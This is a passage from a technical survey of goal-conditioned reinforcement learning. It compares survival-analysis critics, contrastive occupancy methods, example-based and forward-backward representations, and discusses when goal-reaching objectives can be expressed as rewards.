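Arriving sooner on average therefore raises a lower bound on occupancy. The bound is exact if the agent always takes the same number of steps to arrive. If the agent has any chance of never arriving, the expected time is infinite and the bound is useless.

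### A probability for each time step

Many methods estimate hitting times by counting the steps between pairs of states in recordings and training a network to predict the average. Akella shows how this goes wrong when an action can fail. In one example, one action reaches the goal in one step with probability p and otherwise traps the agent forever, while another always reaches it in two steps. Recordings that end in the trap never reach the goal, so they don't affect the average. The network therefore learns distances of 1 and 2 whatever p is, and the agent chooses the risky action even if p is 0.1.

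His alternative, Distributional NCE, splits the contrastive critic's prediction by time. The critic has 21 outputs. Output H estimates whether a candidate is the state exactly H steps ahead, and the last output covers all later steps. As in C-learning, the odds give a ratio:

C_H / (1 − C_H) = P(s_{t+H} = g | s, a) / p(g)

Multiplying each ratio by (1 − γ)γ^(H−1) and summing over H gives the occupancy divided by the marginal, which contrastive RL estimates as a single number. The probabilities for different steps don't have to add up to 1, so an action that rarely reaches the goal can have low probabilities at every step. A classifier that only predicts when the agent will arrive must assign the possible times a total probability of 1, so it can't represent the chance that the agent never arrives.

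These outputs give the chance of being at the goal at each step, not of arriving there for the first time. If the chance is 0.5 at both step 3 and step 4, half of the runs might arrive at step 3 and stay through step 4, or half might arrive at step 3 and leave while the other half arrive at step 4. Distributional NCE therefore still maximises occupancy.

On simulated robot-arm tasks, distance regression learned only to reach a point. Distributional NCE improved on the strongest earlier contrastive method by 24 per cent on a pushing task and 20 per cent on moving a block between bins. A further loss term made the predictions consistent over time. For example, the chance of being at the goal in ten steps should equal the average chance, one step later, of being there in nine. Enforcing this over several steps at once almost always improved results, but enforcing it over single steps sometimes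 made them worse. Akella also reports that maximising the likelihood of reaching the goal gives the agent little incentive to get there sooner.

### Survival value learning

*SVL* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Schramm and colleagues, 2026) optimises arrival itself with ideas from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event such as a patient's death. Here the event is reaching the goal, so "survival" means that the agent hasn't reached it yet, and a good policy shortens survival.

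Their critic learns the hazard h(t), the probability of arriving at step t if the agent hasn't arrived earlier. Multiplying the chances of not arriving gives the survival probability:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

If the agent receives −1 for every step that misses the goal and the episode ends on arrival, the value of an action is

Q(s, a, g) = −Σ γ^(t−1) S(t), with the sum over t = 1, 2, 3, …

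At γ = 0.9, arriving at step 3 has a value of −(1 + 0.9) = −1.9 and arriving at step 10 has a value of about −6.1, regardless of what the agent does afterward.

Recordings that end before the agent reaches the goal also provide information. Suppose one recording reaches the goal at step 2, another reaches it at step 4, and a third stops at step 10 without reaching it. Statisticians call the third recording "right-censored", because it shows only that the arrival time is more than ten steps. The estimated hazard is 1/3 at step 2, 1/2 at step 4, when two recordings are left, and 0 at the other steps. The survival probability after step 4 is therefore 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. Distance regression would use only the two arrivals and predict their average, three steps.

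In the ditch example, the jump has a hazard of 0.2 at the first step and 0 afterwards, so its value is −0.8 × 10 = −8. The bridge takes eight steps and has a value of about −5.2, so the agent chooses the bridge.

This works only if the training goals don't depend on how the jumps turned out. The later online version draws 85 per cent of its goals from the same trajectory's future, 10 per cent at random and 5 per cent from the current state. If the far side makes up a fifth of the random goals, about 92 per cent of the jumps given the far side as their goal would be successes, although only 20 per cent of all jumps succeed. Censoring therefore doesn't remove the bias that Blier and Ollivier found in hindsight relabelling, though the bias matters less for nearly deterministic simulated robots. The method also assumes that when a recording ends doesn't depend on how well the attempt was going.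 A recording that ends because of a fall breaks this assumption, and Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

They compared their critic with a contrastive critic on fixed recordings, training the same kind of actor with each. The numbers are success rates in per cent over four seeds:

| Task | Contrastive critic | Survival critic |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 96 | 96 |
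| Ant, large maze | 89 | 91 |
| Ant, giant maze | 50 | 43 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 62 | 88 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 42 | 66 |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 7 | 45 |

With a second policy to choose subgoals, the survival critic reached 81 per cent in the giant humanoid maze, compared with 12 per cent for HIQL, a TD method with the same two-level design. HIQL did better on most of the ant tasks that required stitching. In the large maze, for example, it reached 67 per cent and the survival critic reached 31 per cent. This fits the earlier evidence that learning from recorded outcomes makes it harder to combine separate trajectories.

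### A humanoid that lunges at its goal

*Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to agents that collect their own data. With a 32-layer network, a simulated humanoid reached its goal in every episode but spent almost no time there, because it lunged at the target at full speed and fell over. A robot arm hit a cube so hard that the cube shot past its target. The fastest solution to such problems typically uses full force throughout, since slowing down before the goal would only delay arrival. Control theorists call this "bang-bang" control.

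An ant trained with the same objective also overshot, but it could turn around and walk back, so it still spent more than 800 of 1,000 steps at the goal. A pure hitting-time objective is therefore most harmful when the robot can't recover from arriving at speed.

Survival RL fixes this by counting an arrival only when the agent matches a sequence of k goals on k consecutive steps. The arrival time is the first of those steps, and the actor trains with the same goal repeated k times. With k = 4, the path that touches the goal only at step 3 never counts as an arrival and has a value of −10. The path that arrives at step 10 and stays keeps its value of −6.1, so the agent now prefers it. With k = 32, the humanoid slowed down as it approached and often stayed standing.

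The paper also proves a bound on the time at the goal. If T is the arrival time under the new definition and H is the length of the episode, then

expected steps at the goal ≥ (1 − p) × (H − E[min(T, H)])

Here p is the highest probability, over all steps after arrival, that the agent is outside the goal. If the agent takes 200 of 1,000 steps to arrive and p is 0.1, it spends an average of at least 0.9 × 800 = 720 steps at the goal. The bound doesn't guarantee that a larger k reduces p, because an agent that stays for exactly k steps and then falls still gets full credit. In experiments with 16-layer networks, p did decrease as k increased. For the arm, it dropped from about 0.3 at k = 4 to nearly 0 at k = 32. For the humanoid, it stayed near 1 up to k = 8 and was still 0.43 at k = 32.

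Contrastive agents can also lunge and fall, even though their objective is occupancy. *Arrive and Survive* traces this to the missing survival mass described earlier. If an agent reaches its goal at step 2 and then falls, ending the episode, its true occupancy at γ = 0.9 is 0.09. But the recording contains only two states after the start, with a total weight of 0.19, and rescaling the weights to sum to 1 raises the estimate to 0.47. An agent that arrives at step 10 and stays gets only 0.387.

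The paper's correction gives such short recordings less weight and trains a small network to predict Z, the discounted share of the future that comes before a failure. The actor then maximises the critic's score plus log Z. On nine of 12 tasks in which failure ends the episode, the corrected method spent clearly more time at the goal than ordinary contrastive RL, and on the other three it spent at least about as much. It needs one extra input, a signal that marks failures.

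### Survival RL against contrastive RL

Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues compared 32-layer Survival RL with Wang and colleagues' 64-layer contrastive agents on 12 tasks, and Survival RL did substantially better on seven. The scores are steps at the goal out of 1,000:

| Tasks | Result for Survival RL |
|---|---|
| Ant mazes | about 800 in all the standard mazes, two to four times the contrastive score |
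| Humanoid on open ground | nearly 600, similar to contrastive RL |
| Humanoid mazes | similar to contrastive RL |
| Arm Push Easy | about 800, similar to contrastive RL but with a shallower network |
| Arm Binpick Hard | similar to contrastive RL |
| Arm Push Hard | worse than contrastive RL |

The paper summarises these results as Survival RL performing equally well on manipulation and two to eight times better on stable, long-horizon locomotion. On Arm Push Hard, the agent rarely touched the cube, so it learned little from relabelling. The locomotion gains come from the ant mazes. In an ant maze enlarged to four times its size, Survival RL still succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time, while contrastive RL succeeded less than 30 per cent.

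The methods also used different discount factors, which could explain part of the gap. Survival RL's default is 0.999 and contrastive RL's is 0.99, so their average look-aheads are 1,000 and 100 steps. The ant needs about 200 steps to cross a standard maze, so it would need perhaps 800 to cross the enlarged one. At γ = 0.99, contrastive RL samples a future state that far ahead only about once in 3,000 draws. A comparison at equal discount factors would show how much of the advantage comes from the survival objective.

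Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *ChronoSRL*, reran Survival RL with its published settings and got a much worse result on manipulation. On two arm tasks, including Arm Push Easy, it spent fewer than 100 steps at the goal, while contrastive RL spent several hundred. The claim of equal performance on manipulation is therefore doubtful until someone explains why the two sets of results differ. The humanoid in *ChronoSRL* also lost more than 40 per cent of each episode to falls, despite training with k = 32. With eight-layer networks, Survival RL reached the goal more often than contrastive RL in three of four ant mazes but less often in the hardest.

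### Do contrastive losses push neighbours apart?

Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues attribute contrastive RL's difficulty with long routes partly to its loss, InfoNCE, which treats every other state in the batch as a wrong answer, even one a centimetre from the right one. They argue that this spreads the encodings evenly and separates states that should stay close, which destroys the structure an agent needs for planning. The hazard loss doesn't force states apart like this.

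The experiments don't test this explanation, because they compare the methods' scores rather than their encodings. The two methods also differ in critic architecture, discount factor and objective. The comparison on fixed recordings is better evidence that the survival critic helps, because the actors were alike, but it doesn't show why it helps.

Bohlinger and Peters did measure encodings, and their results weaken the explanation. In the hardest ant maze, the distances between a survival critic's encodings didn't increase with the time the agent needed to reach the goal, yet the agent performed well. This relationship may matter more for contrastive RL, because its score is a distance or an inner product between the two encodings, whereas the survival critic passes both encodings through another network.

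Survival RL also brings back the success threshold, counting any state within a distance ε of the goal as an arrival. If it required exact matches, S(t) would be 1 at every step in a continuous world with randomness. In the ant and humanoid tasks, ε is the benchmark's scoring threshold, so Survival RL uses more information than contrastive RL about how its performance will be judged.

### Distances measured in time

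ChronoSRL adds a measure of distance based on time. Bohlinger and Peters train the distance between the encodings of a state-action pair and a goal to equal −τ log γ, where τ is the number of steps the agent took to reach the goal. At γ = 0.999, a goal 200 steps away should have a distance of about 0.2. A second loss pushes apart pairs with no recorded arrival until their distance is about 1, which corresponds to roughly 1,000 steps.

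The policy doesn't use this distance, because the distance ignores failures. Suppose two actions take 200 steps whenever they succeed, but one succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. Both have a distance of 0.2. Their survival values over a 1,000-step window are −226 and −587, so the first action correctly scores higher. ChronoSRL therefore uses its encodings to predict both the hazard of arriving at each step and the probability of being near the goal at each later step (occupancy). The policy maximises a weighted sum of the two resulting values, with more weight on occupancy when more episodes end early.

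The next table shows the average number of steps at the goal over the whole training run, for versions with one component changed:

| Version | Humanoid | Ant Hardest Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 541 | 682 |
| No distance losses | 508 | 647 |
| Arrival times shuffled between examples | 505 | 674 |
| No occupancy prediction | 286 | 681 |
| One action at a time instead of two | 475 | 486 |
| Policy follows the distance alone | 17 | 70 |

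Occupancy prediction matters most for the humanoid. Without it, the robot still reached the goal in 98 per cent of episodes but lost 426 of 1,000 steps to falls, compared with 106 for the full method. Since both versions required 32 consecutive matches, that requirement alone doesn't make the humanoid stable.

The distance losses contributed less. In the hardest maze, they produced distances that closely followed the remaining time, with a rank correlation of 0.93, but overestimated it several-fold. Shuffling the arrival times barely reduced performance in that maze, so accurate temporal distances can't explain most of the method's success. The full method reached the goal in at least 98 per cent of episodes in all four ant mazes, but it failed on the arm tasks, as Survival RL did in the same experiments. In the arm tasks, the goal was the position of an object that rarely moved, so only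 3 to 4 per cent of the relabelled examples had a goal that the agent had yet to reach.

Bohlinger and Peters also tested agents on a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, with goals that included a walking speed, so staying at the goal meant holding that speed. ChronoSRL learned to do this, while the contrastive agents learned to fall in the commanded direction. A PPO agent with a hand-designed reward was more accurate than ChronoSRL, with a speed error of 0.07 metres per second compared with 0.1 to 0.2.

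The researchers added 23 weighted penalties to ChronoSRL's measure of time to make the robot move acceptably, so a step with a penalty counts as more than one step. When the goal was a position and a heading, the robot learned to walk there backwards until they added another penalty for walking backwards.

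## Tasks that a single goal state cannot express

A goal state describes one situation that the agent should bring about. It does not specify which hazards to avoid on the way, how to limit the use of resources such as energy, or how much of one outcome the user would give up for another. Bohlinger and Peters added 23 penalties to ChronoSRL because a goal position does not specify how the robot should move.

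Suppose two policies divide the agent's discounted time as follows:

| Policy | Goal | Hazard | Elsewhere | Average reward with +1 at the goal, −1 at the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

An agent that maximises the occupancy of the goal chooses A, but with these rewards B is better. The right choice depends on the size of the penalty, which no goal state contains. If the penalty for the hazard is c, A earns 0.5 − 0.2c, which is less than B's 0.4 whenever c is above 0.5.

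The hazard's 0.2 is the share of discounted time the agent spends in the hazard, not the probability of an accident. At γ = 0.99, an agent that is in the hazard only on step 5 has a hazard occupancy of 0.01 × 0.99⁴, or about 0.0096. If that step destroys the robot, a penalty of 1 is far too small.

The user can sometimes choose a goal state that accounts for a hazard. A broken vase stays broken, so a goal state with an intact vase rules out routes that break it. But this works only if the damage is still visible at the end, and it makes an intact vase a requirement instead of assigning a finite penalty to breaking it.

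### From occupancy to any reward

A policy's occupancy is enough to calculate its Q-function for any reward that depends on the state, as Carvalho and colleagues and *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) point out. To derive the formula, let r(x) be the reward for being in state x. The Q-function adds up the expected rewards of all future steps:

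Q(s, a) = Σ γ^(Δ−1) Σ P(s_{t+Δ} = x | s, a) r(x), with the sums over Δ = 1, 2, 3, … and all states x

Each state's reward is the same at every step, so we can add up over time first. For each x, the sum of γ^(Δ−1) P(s_{t+Δ} = x | s, a) is its occupancy divided by 1 − γ. Therefore

Q(s, a) = Σ p(x | s, a) r(x) / (1 − γ) = E[r(s_f)] / (1 − γ)

where s_f comes from the occupancy. At γ = 0.9, A is worth 3 and B is worth 4. For a cost that depends on the action, such as motor power, the agent has to predict future pairs of states and actions.

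The formula also works with a contrastive critic, because the critic estimates the ratio of occupancy to marginal. If the goal makes up 0.1 of the data and the hazard 0.02, A's ratios are 5 for the goal and 10 for the hazard. Weighting each state's reward by its ratio and averaging over the data gives 0.1 × 5 − 0.02 × 10 = 0.3, as before. *Intention-Conditioned Flow Occupancy Models* (Zheng, Park and colleagues, 2025) used contrastive RL and TD InfoNCE in this way as baselines.

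However, the formula evaluates only the policy whose occupancy the agent has learned. Suppose a robot has almost always turned right at the first junction, towards a charging dock. On the few occasions when it went left, it turned back at a second junction, just before a storeroom. A new reward is 1 in the storeroom and 0.1 at the dock. Turning left at the first junction still gets a lower value than turning right, because under the old policy the robot would turn back before the storeroom and reach the dock later. A robot that picks the highest-valued action would enter the storeroom from the second junction but would still turn right at the first. To reach the storeroom from the first junction, it would have to learn the improved policy's occupancy and then improve the policy again.

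### Examples of success instead of a goal

Instead of a single goal state, a user can provide a collection of states in which the task is solved. In *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021), the user might supply observations of open doors, and the agent learns to reach states like them. The user doesn't have to know how the agent could open a door. With only one example, the problem reduces to ordinary goal-reaching.

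The algorithm, recursive classification of examples (RCE), trains a classifier C(s, a) to predict whether the agent will solve the task later. Each update uses three kinds of labels:

- A success example, with an action from the current policy, gets the label 1 and the weight 1 − γ.
- A recorded state and action get the label 0 and the weight 1.
- The same recorded pair also gets the label 1 with the weight γw, where w is the classifier's average odds at the next step.

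This is C-learning's recursion with the user's examples in place of recorded next states. Apart from a constant factor, the best possible odds satisfy

odds(s, a) = (1 − γ) p(success | s) + γ E[odds(s′, a′)]

RCE therefore behaves like Q-learning with the reward (1 − γ) p(success | s), although neither the user nor the algorithm computes that reward. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that RCE converges in finite environments with a fixed set of recorded transitions.

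The examples alone don't determine p(success | s). Suppose a person tidies a room and supplies 50 examples of an object on a high shelf and 50 of it on a low shelf. If the person tried the high shelf 500 times and the low one 50 times, the success rate is 10 per cent for the high shelf and 100 per cent for the low one. Swapping the numbers of attempts would swap the rates. RCE assumes that the person visited each state as often as it occurs in the robot's own data. A robot that mostly works near the floor might have five times as many recordings of the low shelf as of the high one. RCE's implicit reward would then be five times as high for the high shelf, even though the person expressed no preference.

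Eysenbach and colleagues also analyse a cautious version of RCE that assumes the least favourable visiting frequencies. Its best policy spreads its time over many of the examples instead of settling on the easiest ones. Ordinary RCE can behave similarly when it keeps collecting data, because an example state loses value as it becomes more common in that data. In a small navigation test with two groups of success states, an agent trained on fixed data went to the nearer group, while one that kept collecting data visited both. Which behaviour is better depends on whether the user wanted both outcomes or would accept either.

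The main experiments used seven simulated manipulation tasks with 200 success examples each. RCE outperformed all the alternatives, most of which first learn a reward function from the examples and then optimise it. None of the alternatives made any progress on moving an object between bins or hammering a nail, both of which RCE learned. RCE often needs far fewer than 200 examples. It did about as well with 100 for reaching, 20 for pushing and one for opening a drawer.

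In one task with camera images, the robot had to reach an object whose size changed in every episode, so it could never reproduce an example exactly. RCE still learned the task, which is good evidence that a set of examples can specify something more general than a single goal state. But on image versions of the harder manipulation tasks, RCE and all the alternatives failed.

Success examples don't solve the hazard problem by themselves. If all the examples show the goal, the agent loses only time by passing through the hazard, so it still prefers A. In theory, the user could choose examples that give the goal a success probability of 1, ordinary states ½ and the hazard 0. A would then average 0.5 + 0.3 × ½ = 0.65 and B would average 0.4 + 0.6 × ½ = 0.7. But the user would then be setting rewards through the frequencies of the examples, and most of the examples would no longer show success.

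The user therefore exercises judgement in choosing which states to include and how often each kind appears. Incidental details in the examples also matter. In the pushing task, every example showed the gripper touching the puck. For clearing a table, Eysenbach and colleagues made the examples by deleting the object from the simulation, so the examples did not specify where it should go.

### Learning a policy for every reward in advance

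RCE trains a new policy for each set of examples. Touati and Ollivier wanted to do all the learning before anyone chooses a task. In *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, they introduced forward-backward (FB) representations, which consist of two networks. The forward network F takes a state, an action and a task vector z, and the backward network B takes a candidate future state x. Each outputs a list of d numbers, and training makes their inner product match a ratio:

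F(s, a, z) · B(x) = p(x | s, a) / p(x)

Here p(x | s, a) is the occupancy of a policy π_z, which is different for each z. (The paper uses future pairs of states and actions, and leaves out the factor 1 − γ.) In contrastive RL, the inner product is the logarithm of this ratio. FB uses the ratio itself, so the rewards of different states can be added up inside the inner product:

Q(s, a) = Σ p(x) [F(s, a, z) · B(x)] r(x) / (1 − γ) = F(s, a, z) · z_r / (1 − γ)

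The task vector z_r is the average of r(x)B(x) over the training data. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) describes this step as a projection from reward functions to a short vector, and extends the method to objectives that no fixed reward can express.

FB gets around the problem of the two junctions by learning a whole family of policies. For each z, the policy π_z picks the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. Training repeats three steps:

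1. Draw a random z, a recorded transition and an unrelated state x.
2. Let π_z choose the action a′ at the next state s′.
3. Raise the prediction for the state and action just recorded, and move the prediction for x towards γ times the prediction for x from s′ and a′.

Once a user supplies a reward, the agent computes z_r and follows the corresponding policy. If training was perfect, F · z_r ranks actions exactly as that policy's Q-function does. The policy then always takes the action with the highest value under its own Q-function, so it is optimal.

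For a task with a hazard, the user can set the vector directly:

z = B(goal) − λB(hazard)

But λ has to account for how common each state is in the data as well as how bad the hazard is. Suppose two actions lead to the occupancies of A and B in the earlier example. The ratios for the goal and the hazard are 5 and 10 for A, and 4 and 0 for B. To make the hazard as bad as the goal is good, λ has to be the hazard's frequency in the data divided by the goal's, 0.02/0.1 = 0.2, which gives scores of 3 for A and 4 for B. At λ = 0.05, A scores 4.5 and ranks above B. Averaging r(x)B(x) over the data makes this correction automatically.

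Touati and Ollivier tested FB in two mazes, on a simulated robot arm and in the video game *Ms. Pacman*, with three random seeds each. With enough dimensions, FB matched Q-learning methods designed for goal-reaching. They also added forbidden areas after training and asked agents to go to the nearer of two goals. The agents succeeded, but Touati and Ollivier give only example trajectories for these tasks, not success rates.

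A short task vector can't retain every detail of a reward. In one maze, an agent with a 25-dimensional representation often stopped right next to its goal because the representation blurred nearby places together. It could blur a small hazard in the same way, or lose it completely if the hazard's reward is uncorrelated with B, since FB treats such rewards as zero.

### Can FB learn what it promises?

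*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that an exact FB representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs. For a robot with continuous joint angles, that number is infinite. If the representation has fewer dimensions, the error in the optimal Q-values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards.

Touati and Ollivier had proved a bound on the reward lost to prediction error, but it is useful only when predictions are very accurate. For rewards between 0 and 1, the policy loses at most 3ε/(1 − γ) in total discounted reward, where ε is the average error in the predicted ratio without the factor 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, the bound is 300ε. The total can't exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if ε is below a third, even though the predicted ratio averages 100.

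Training is also circular, because the occupancies depend on the policies and the policies depend on F. The usual convergence proof for Q-learning therefore doesn't apply, and no one has yet established whether FB converges. In a test with three states and three actions, FB's predictions still had noticeable errors after 100,000 training steps.

Zheng and colleagues propose one-step FB, which avoids the circular dependence by predicting only the occupancy of the policy that collected the data. In the three-state test, its errors fell below one in a million. One-step FB then improves the policy once for each task vector, so the problem of the two junctions returns. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting policies may be suboptimal for tasks that need several rounds of improvement.

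They compared the two on ten groups of simulated tasks, without any further training after the reward was known. Four of the groups show how much the results varied (higher scores are better):

| Tasks | FB | One-step FB | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 400 | 379 | 619 |
| Four-legged robot | 246 | 645 | 546 |
| Ant, large maze | 25 | 30 | 34 |
| Moving one cube | 2 | 3 | 30 |

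One-step FB scored 1.4 times as high as FB on average, though the abstract gives an average improvement of 24 per cent without naming the comparison. One-step FB's success suggests that simpler training often matters more than the lost rounds of improvement. But both versions did badly at moving a cube to a goal, where the best method learns a distance between states. Zheng and colleagues suspect that one-step FB struggles because a reward for a single goal reduces the task vector to a single backward encoding. An agent that can in theory handle any reward may therefore be much worse at reaching goals than one trained to reach them.

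*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) keeps FB's family of policies but argues for an extra adaptation step to search it more carefully, because the policy that z_r selects may not be the best one available.

With FB, the user makes the main value judgement after training, by choosing the task vector or the reward function behind it. The designer makes an earlier one by deciding which parts of the state B receives. In *Ms. Pacman*, B received only the player's position, so users could reward or forbid places on the screen but couldn't reward keeping a certain distance from the monsters.

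### Adding rewards after pre-training

*Intention-Conditioned Flow Occupancy Models* introduces InFOM, a method that does not compress the reward into a task vector. InFOM first learns from recordings without rewards and then fine-tunes on recordings with rewards. It generates possible future states rather than scoring candidate states as a contrastive critic does. To generate them, it uses flow matching, in which a network gradually turns random noise into a sample.

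The recordings may come from many people doing different tasks. A model that didn't account for this would predict the future under an average of their policies, as contrastive RL's critic did at the fork with ten rooms. InFOM therefore adds a hidden variable z for the person's intention. It assumes that two consecutive steps share one intention, so an encoder can infer z from the next state and action. The model is trained with temporal-difference (TD) learning, which lets it combine parts of different recordings.

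Fine-tuning has four parts:

1. Train a network to predict the reward of each state from the labelled data.
2. Draw random intentions, generate 16 future states for each, average their predicted rewards and divide by 1 − γ.
3. Train one Q-function towards the higher of these estimates.
4. Train the policy to choose actions with high Q-values while staying close to the recorded actions.

The third part weights underestimates at least 9 times as heavily as overestimates in every setting used. With a factor of 9, two equally common intentions with average rewards of 0.3 and 0.4 give a result of 0.39 instead of the plain average of 0.35. This lets the agent pick the best behaviour in the data for the new reward. It can find the optimal policy only if pre-training captured an intention that suits the task. For example, if nobody in the recordings avoided the hazard, the model may not have learned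 a safe intention.

This step can also bias the Q-function towards estimates that are high only by chance. With only 16 samples, A's average exceeds B's more than a quarter of the time. Zheng and colleagues suspect that noise in these estimates explains why results on some tasks varied between random seeds.

InFOM was tested on 40 simulated tasks, four of them with camera images, against eight other ways of pre-training and fine-tuning. Its median improvement in returns was 1.8-fold. On the harder manipulation tasks, its success rate was 36 per cent higher than that of the best alternative. The largest gain, about twentyfold, was on a robot arm with rare rewards, where the alternatives barely made progress.

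An ablation on two tasks illustrates the formula's limit. The researchers removed the intentions from InFOM, so that the model predicted the average policy's occupancy, and improved the policy once. This version did significantly worse than InFOM on both tasks. Accurate predictions of the future are therefore not enough if they cover only one mixed policy.

Human judgement enters InFOM through the reward labels, and it used 500,000 of them per task. Pre-training used 5 million unlabelled transitions on one benchmark and 1 million on the other, so the second had one labelled transition for every two unlabelled ones. The labels came from reward functions that the benchmarks' designers had already written. For a new task on a real robot, someone would have to write a reward function or score the recordings, and would have to decide how bad the hazard is compared with missing the goal.

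## Whether reaching a state is a reward in other words

InFOM's labels bring back the reward function that C-learning and contrastive RL left out. Those two methods work "without a reward" only in some senses. No person writes a reward function for them, and it is mostly true that no rewards appear in their training data, but a reward function could represent their objective.

### What people write and what the data contain

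HER needs a function that compares the object's position with the goal. C-learning and contrastive RL don't need one, but human standards of success can still influence them. Eysenbach and colleagues tuned C-learning's discount factor for each task and measured performance by a distance they had chosen. That distance therefore probably affected the algorithm's objective, even though the algorithm never received it as an input.

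Contrastive RL trains on states, actions and later states. A label of 1 or 0 shows whether a candidate state came from the same trajectory, not whether the agent succeeded or failed. Every state is a positive example for the actions that led to it and a negative example for others, so no state is labelled as better than another. A user can command a different goal without changing any labels, whereas hindsight experience replay (HER) has to recompute its rewards.

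C-learning is a less clear case because its Bellman equation contains a reward that the algorithm never computes. When the next state is the goal, the update raises the goal's score with weight 1 − γ, which on average has the same effect as this reward. One could say that the data contain samples of the reward, though no person assigned them.

### Goal occupancy is an average reward

The claim about representation fails because a policy's average reward is linear in its occupancy. As derived earlier, the average reward is each state's reward times its occupancy, added up over all states. If two policies score 0.2 and 0.6, tossing a coin at the start to choose between them therefore scores 0.4. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes ordinary reward maximisation as a linear program, which means choosing, from the possible occupancies, the one with the highest weighted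 sum.

Goal-reaching is the special case in which the goal has weight 1 and every other state has weight 0. In a continuous world, the reward r_g replaces these weights, where r_g is the scaled density of reaching the goal on the next step. A fixed reward function can therefore represent the objective exactly.

### What the reward hypothesis requires

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis extends this to everything we mean by goals and purposes, which he thinks we can treat as maximising the expected sum of a single number the agent receives. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when this is true. They define a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. They prove that a reward depending only on the latest step can represent the preference if and only if it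 satisfies five axioms:

- Completeness: for any two distributions, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third option, at the same odds, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
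- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a discount factor for that step.

Goal occupancy satisfies all five conditions. For example, suppose one history reaches the goal immediately and is worth 1, while another misses it and is worth 0. With γ = 0.9, adding an extra step outside the goal to the start of both makes them worth 0.9 and 0, so the difference shrinks by the required factor.

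The discount may vary from step to step, so the theorem also covers the objective of arriving as soon as possible. The reward is then −1 per step, and a discount of 0 on arrival means that later rewards don't count. Bowling and colleagues compare policies over longer and longer horizons, which also avoids Kaelbling's infinite averages. In the earlier gamble, an agent has an even chance of arriving on step 1 or never. Over a horizon of n steps, the gamble takes (n + 1)/2 steps on average and the sure route takes 20, so the sure route is better at every horizon beyond 39 steps.

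Survival RL's requirement of k consecutive matches violates the last axiom, because the value of a step at the goal depends on the steps around it. The axiom holds again if the state includes a counter of consecutive matches.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that rewards can encode only goals whose outcomes are comparable and measurable on a common scale. A single goal state easily meets this condition because it leaves out every other outcome the user might need to weigh against it.

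### Dividing time equally between two rooms

Some objectives based on future states have no equivalent reward. Suppose a robot starts in room A and can stay or switch to room B at every step, with γ = 0.9. The user wants it to divide its time equally, so we score each policy by the product of the two occupancies:

| Policy | Room A | Room B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Move to B and stay | 0 | 1 | 0 |
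| Switch at every step | 0.474 | 0.526 | 0.249 |
| Toss a fair coin at every step | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

If the reward depends only on which room the robot is in, it can't make dividing time equally between the rooms the only best policy. If one room gives more reward, the robot should spend all its time there, and if both give the same, every policy is equally good.

Rewards that also depend on the action don't solve the problem. In a finite environment, every fixed reward function has at least one optimal policy that always takes the same action in the same state. The first three rows show everything such a policy can do here, and none of them divides the time equally, so any reward that makes the coin-tossing policy optimal also makes one of these unequal policies optimal. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) uses this kind of argument to prove that, for some objectives, no fixed reward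 has the same set of best occupancies as the objective.

In this example, a fixed reward can come close, because a reward for switching selects the third policy. But if the user wanted the robot to spend 70 per cent of its time in A, the closest of the three policies would miss that target by more than 20 percentage points.

The objective breaks the independence axiom. Spending all the time in A is as bad as spending it all in B, so by independence a coin toss between the two must be equally bad. The product instead gives this coin toss the highest score, because its average occupancy is half in A and half in B.

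A limit on time in a hazard violates independence in the same way. Suppose the robot may spend at most 0.1 of its discounted time in the hazard. A policy that spends 0.5 at the goal and 0.2 in the hazard exceeds the limit, so it is worse than one that spends 0.4 at the goal and none in the hazard. Choosing between the two policies with equal probability gives an average of 0.1 in the hazard, which meets the limit, and 0.45 at the goal, which is better than theSafe policy's 0.4. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constraints can also violate continuity.

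### Equal on average or equal in every run

A robot that tosses a coin once to choose between two rooms, and then stays in the chosen room, divides its time equally on average but leaves one room empty in every run. Someone who wants a security robot to guard both rooms would not accept this.

Equal division within each run is a different objective, and it violates a different axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Independence now holds because each complete history has its own value. But while an afternoon in A and an afternoon in B are equally good on their own, the afternoon in B is better after a morning in A. A reward could represent this preference if the state included the time already spent in each room.

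*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* notes that recent research has begun to study objectives for a finite number of trials instead of expected occupancy. It adds that non-linear objectives violate the key assumption behind TD learning. TD learning needs a value for the future that it can add to the present reward, but with a non-linear objective here, the value of time in A depends on how much time the robot spends in B overall.

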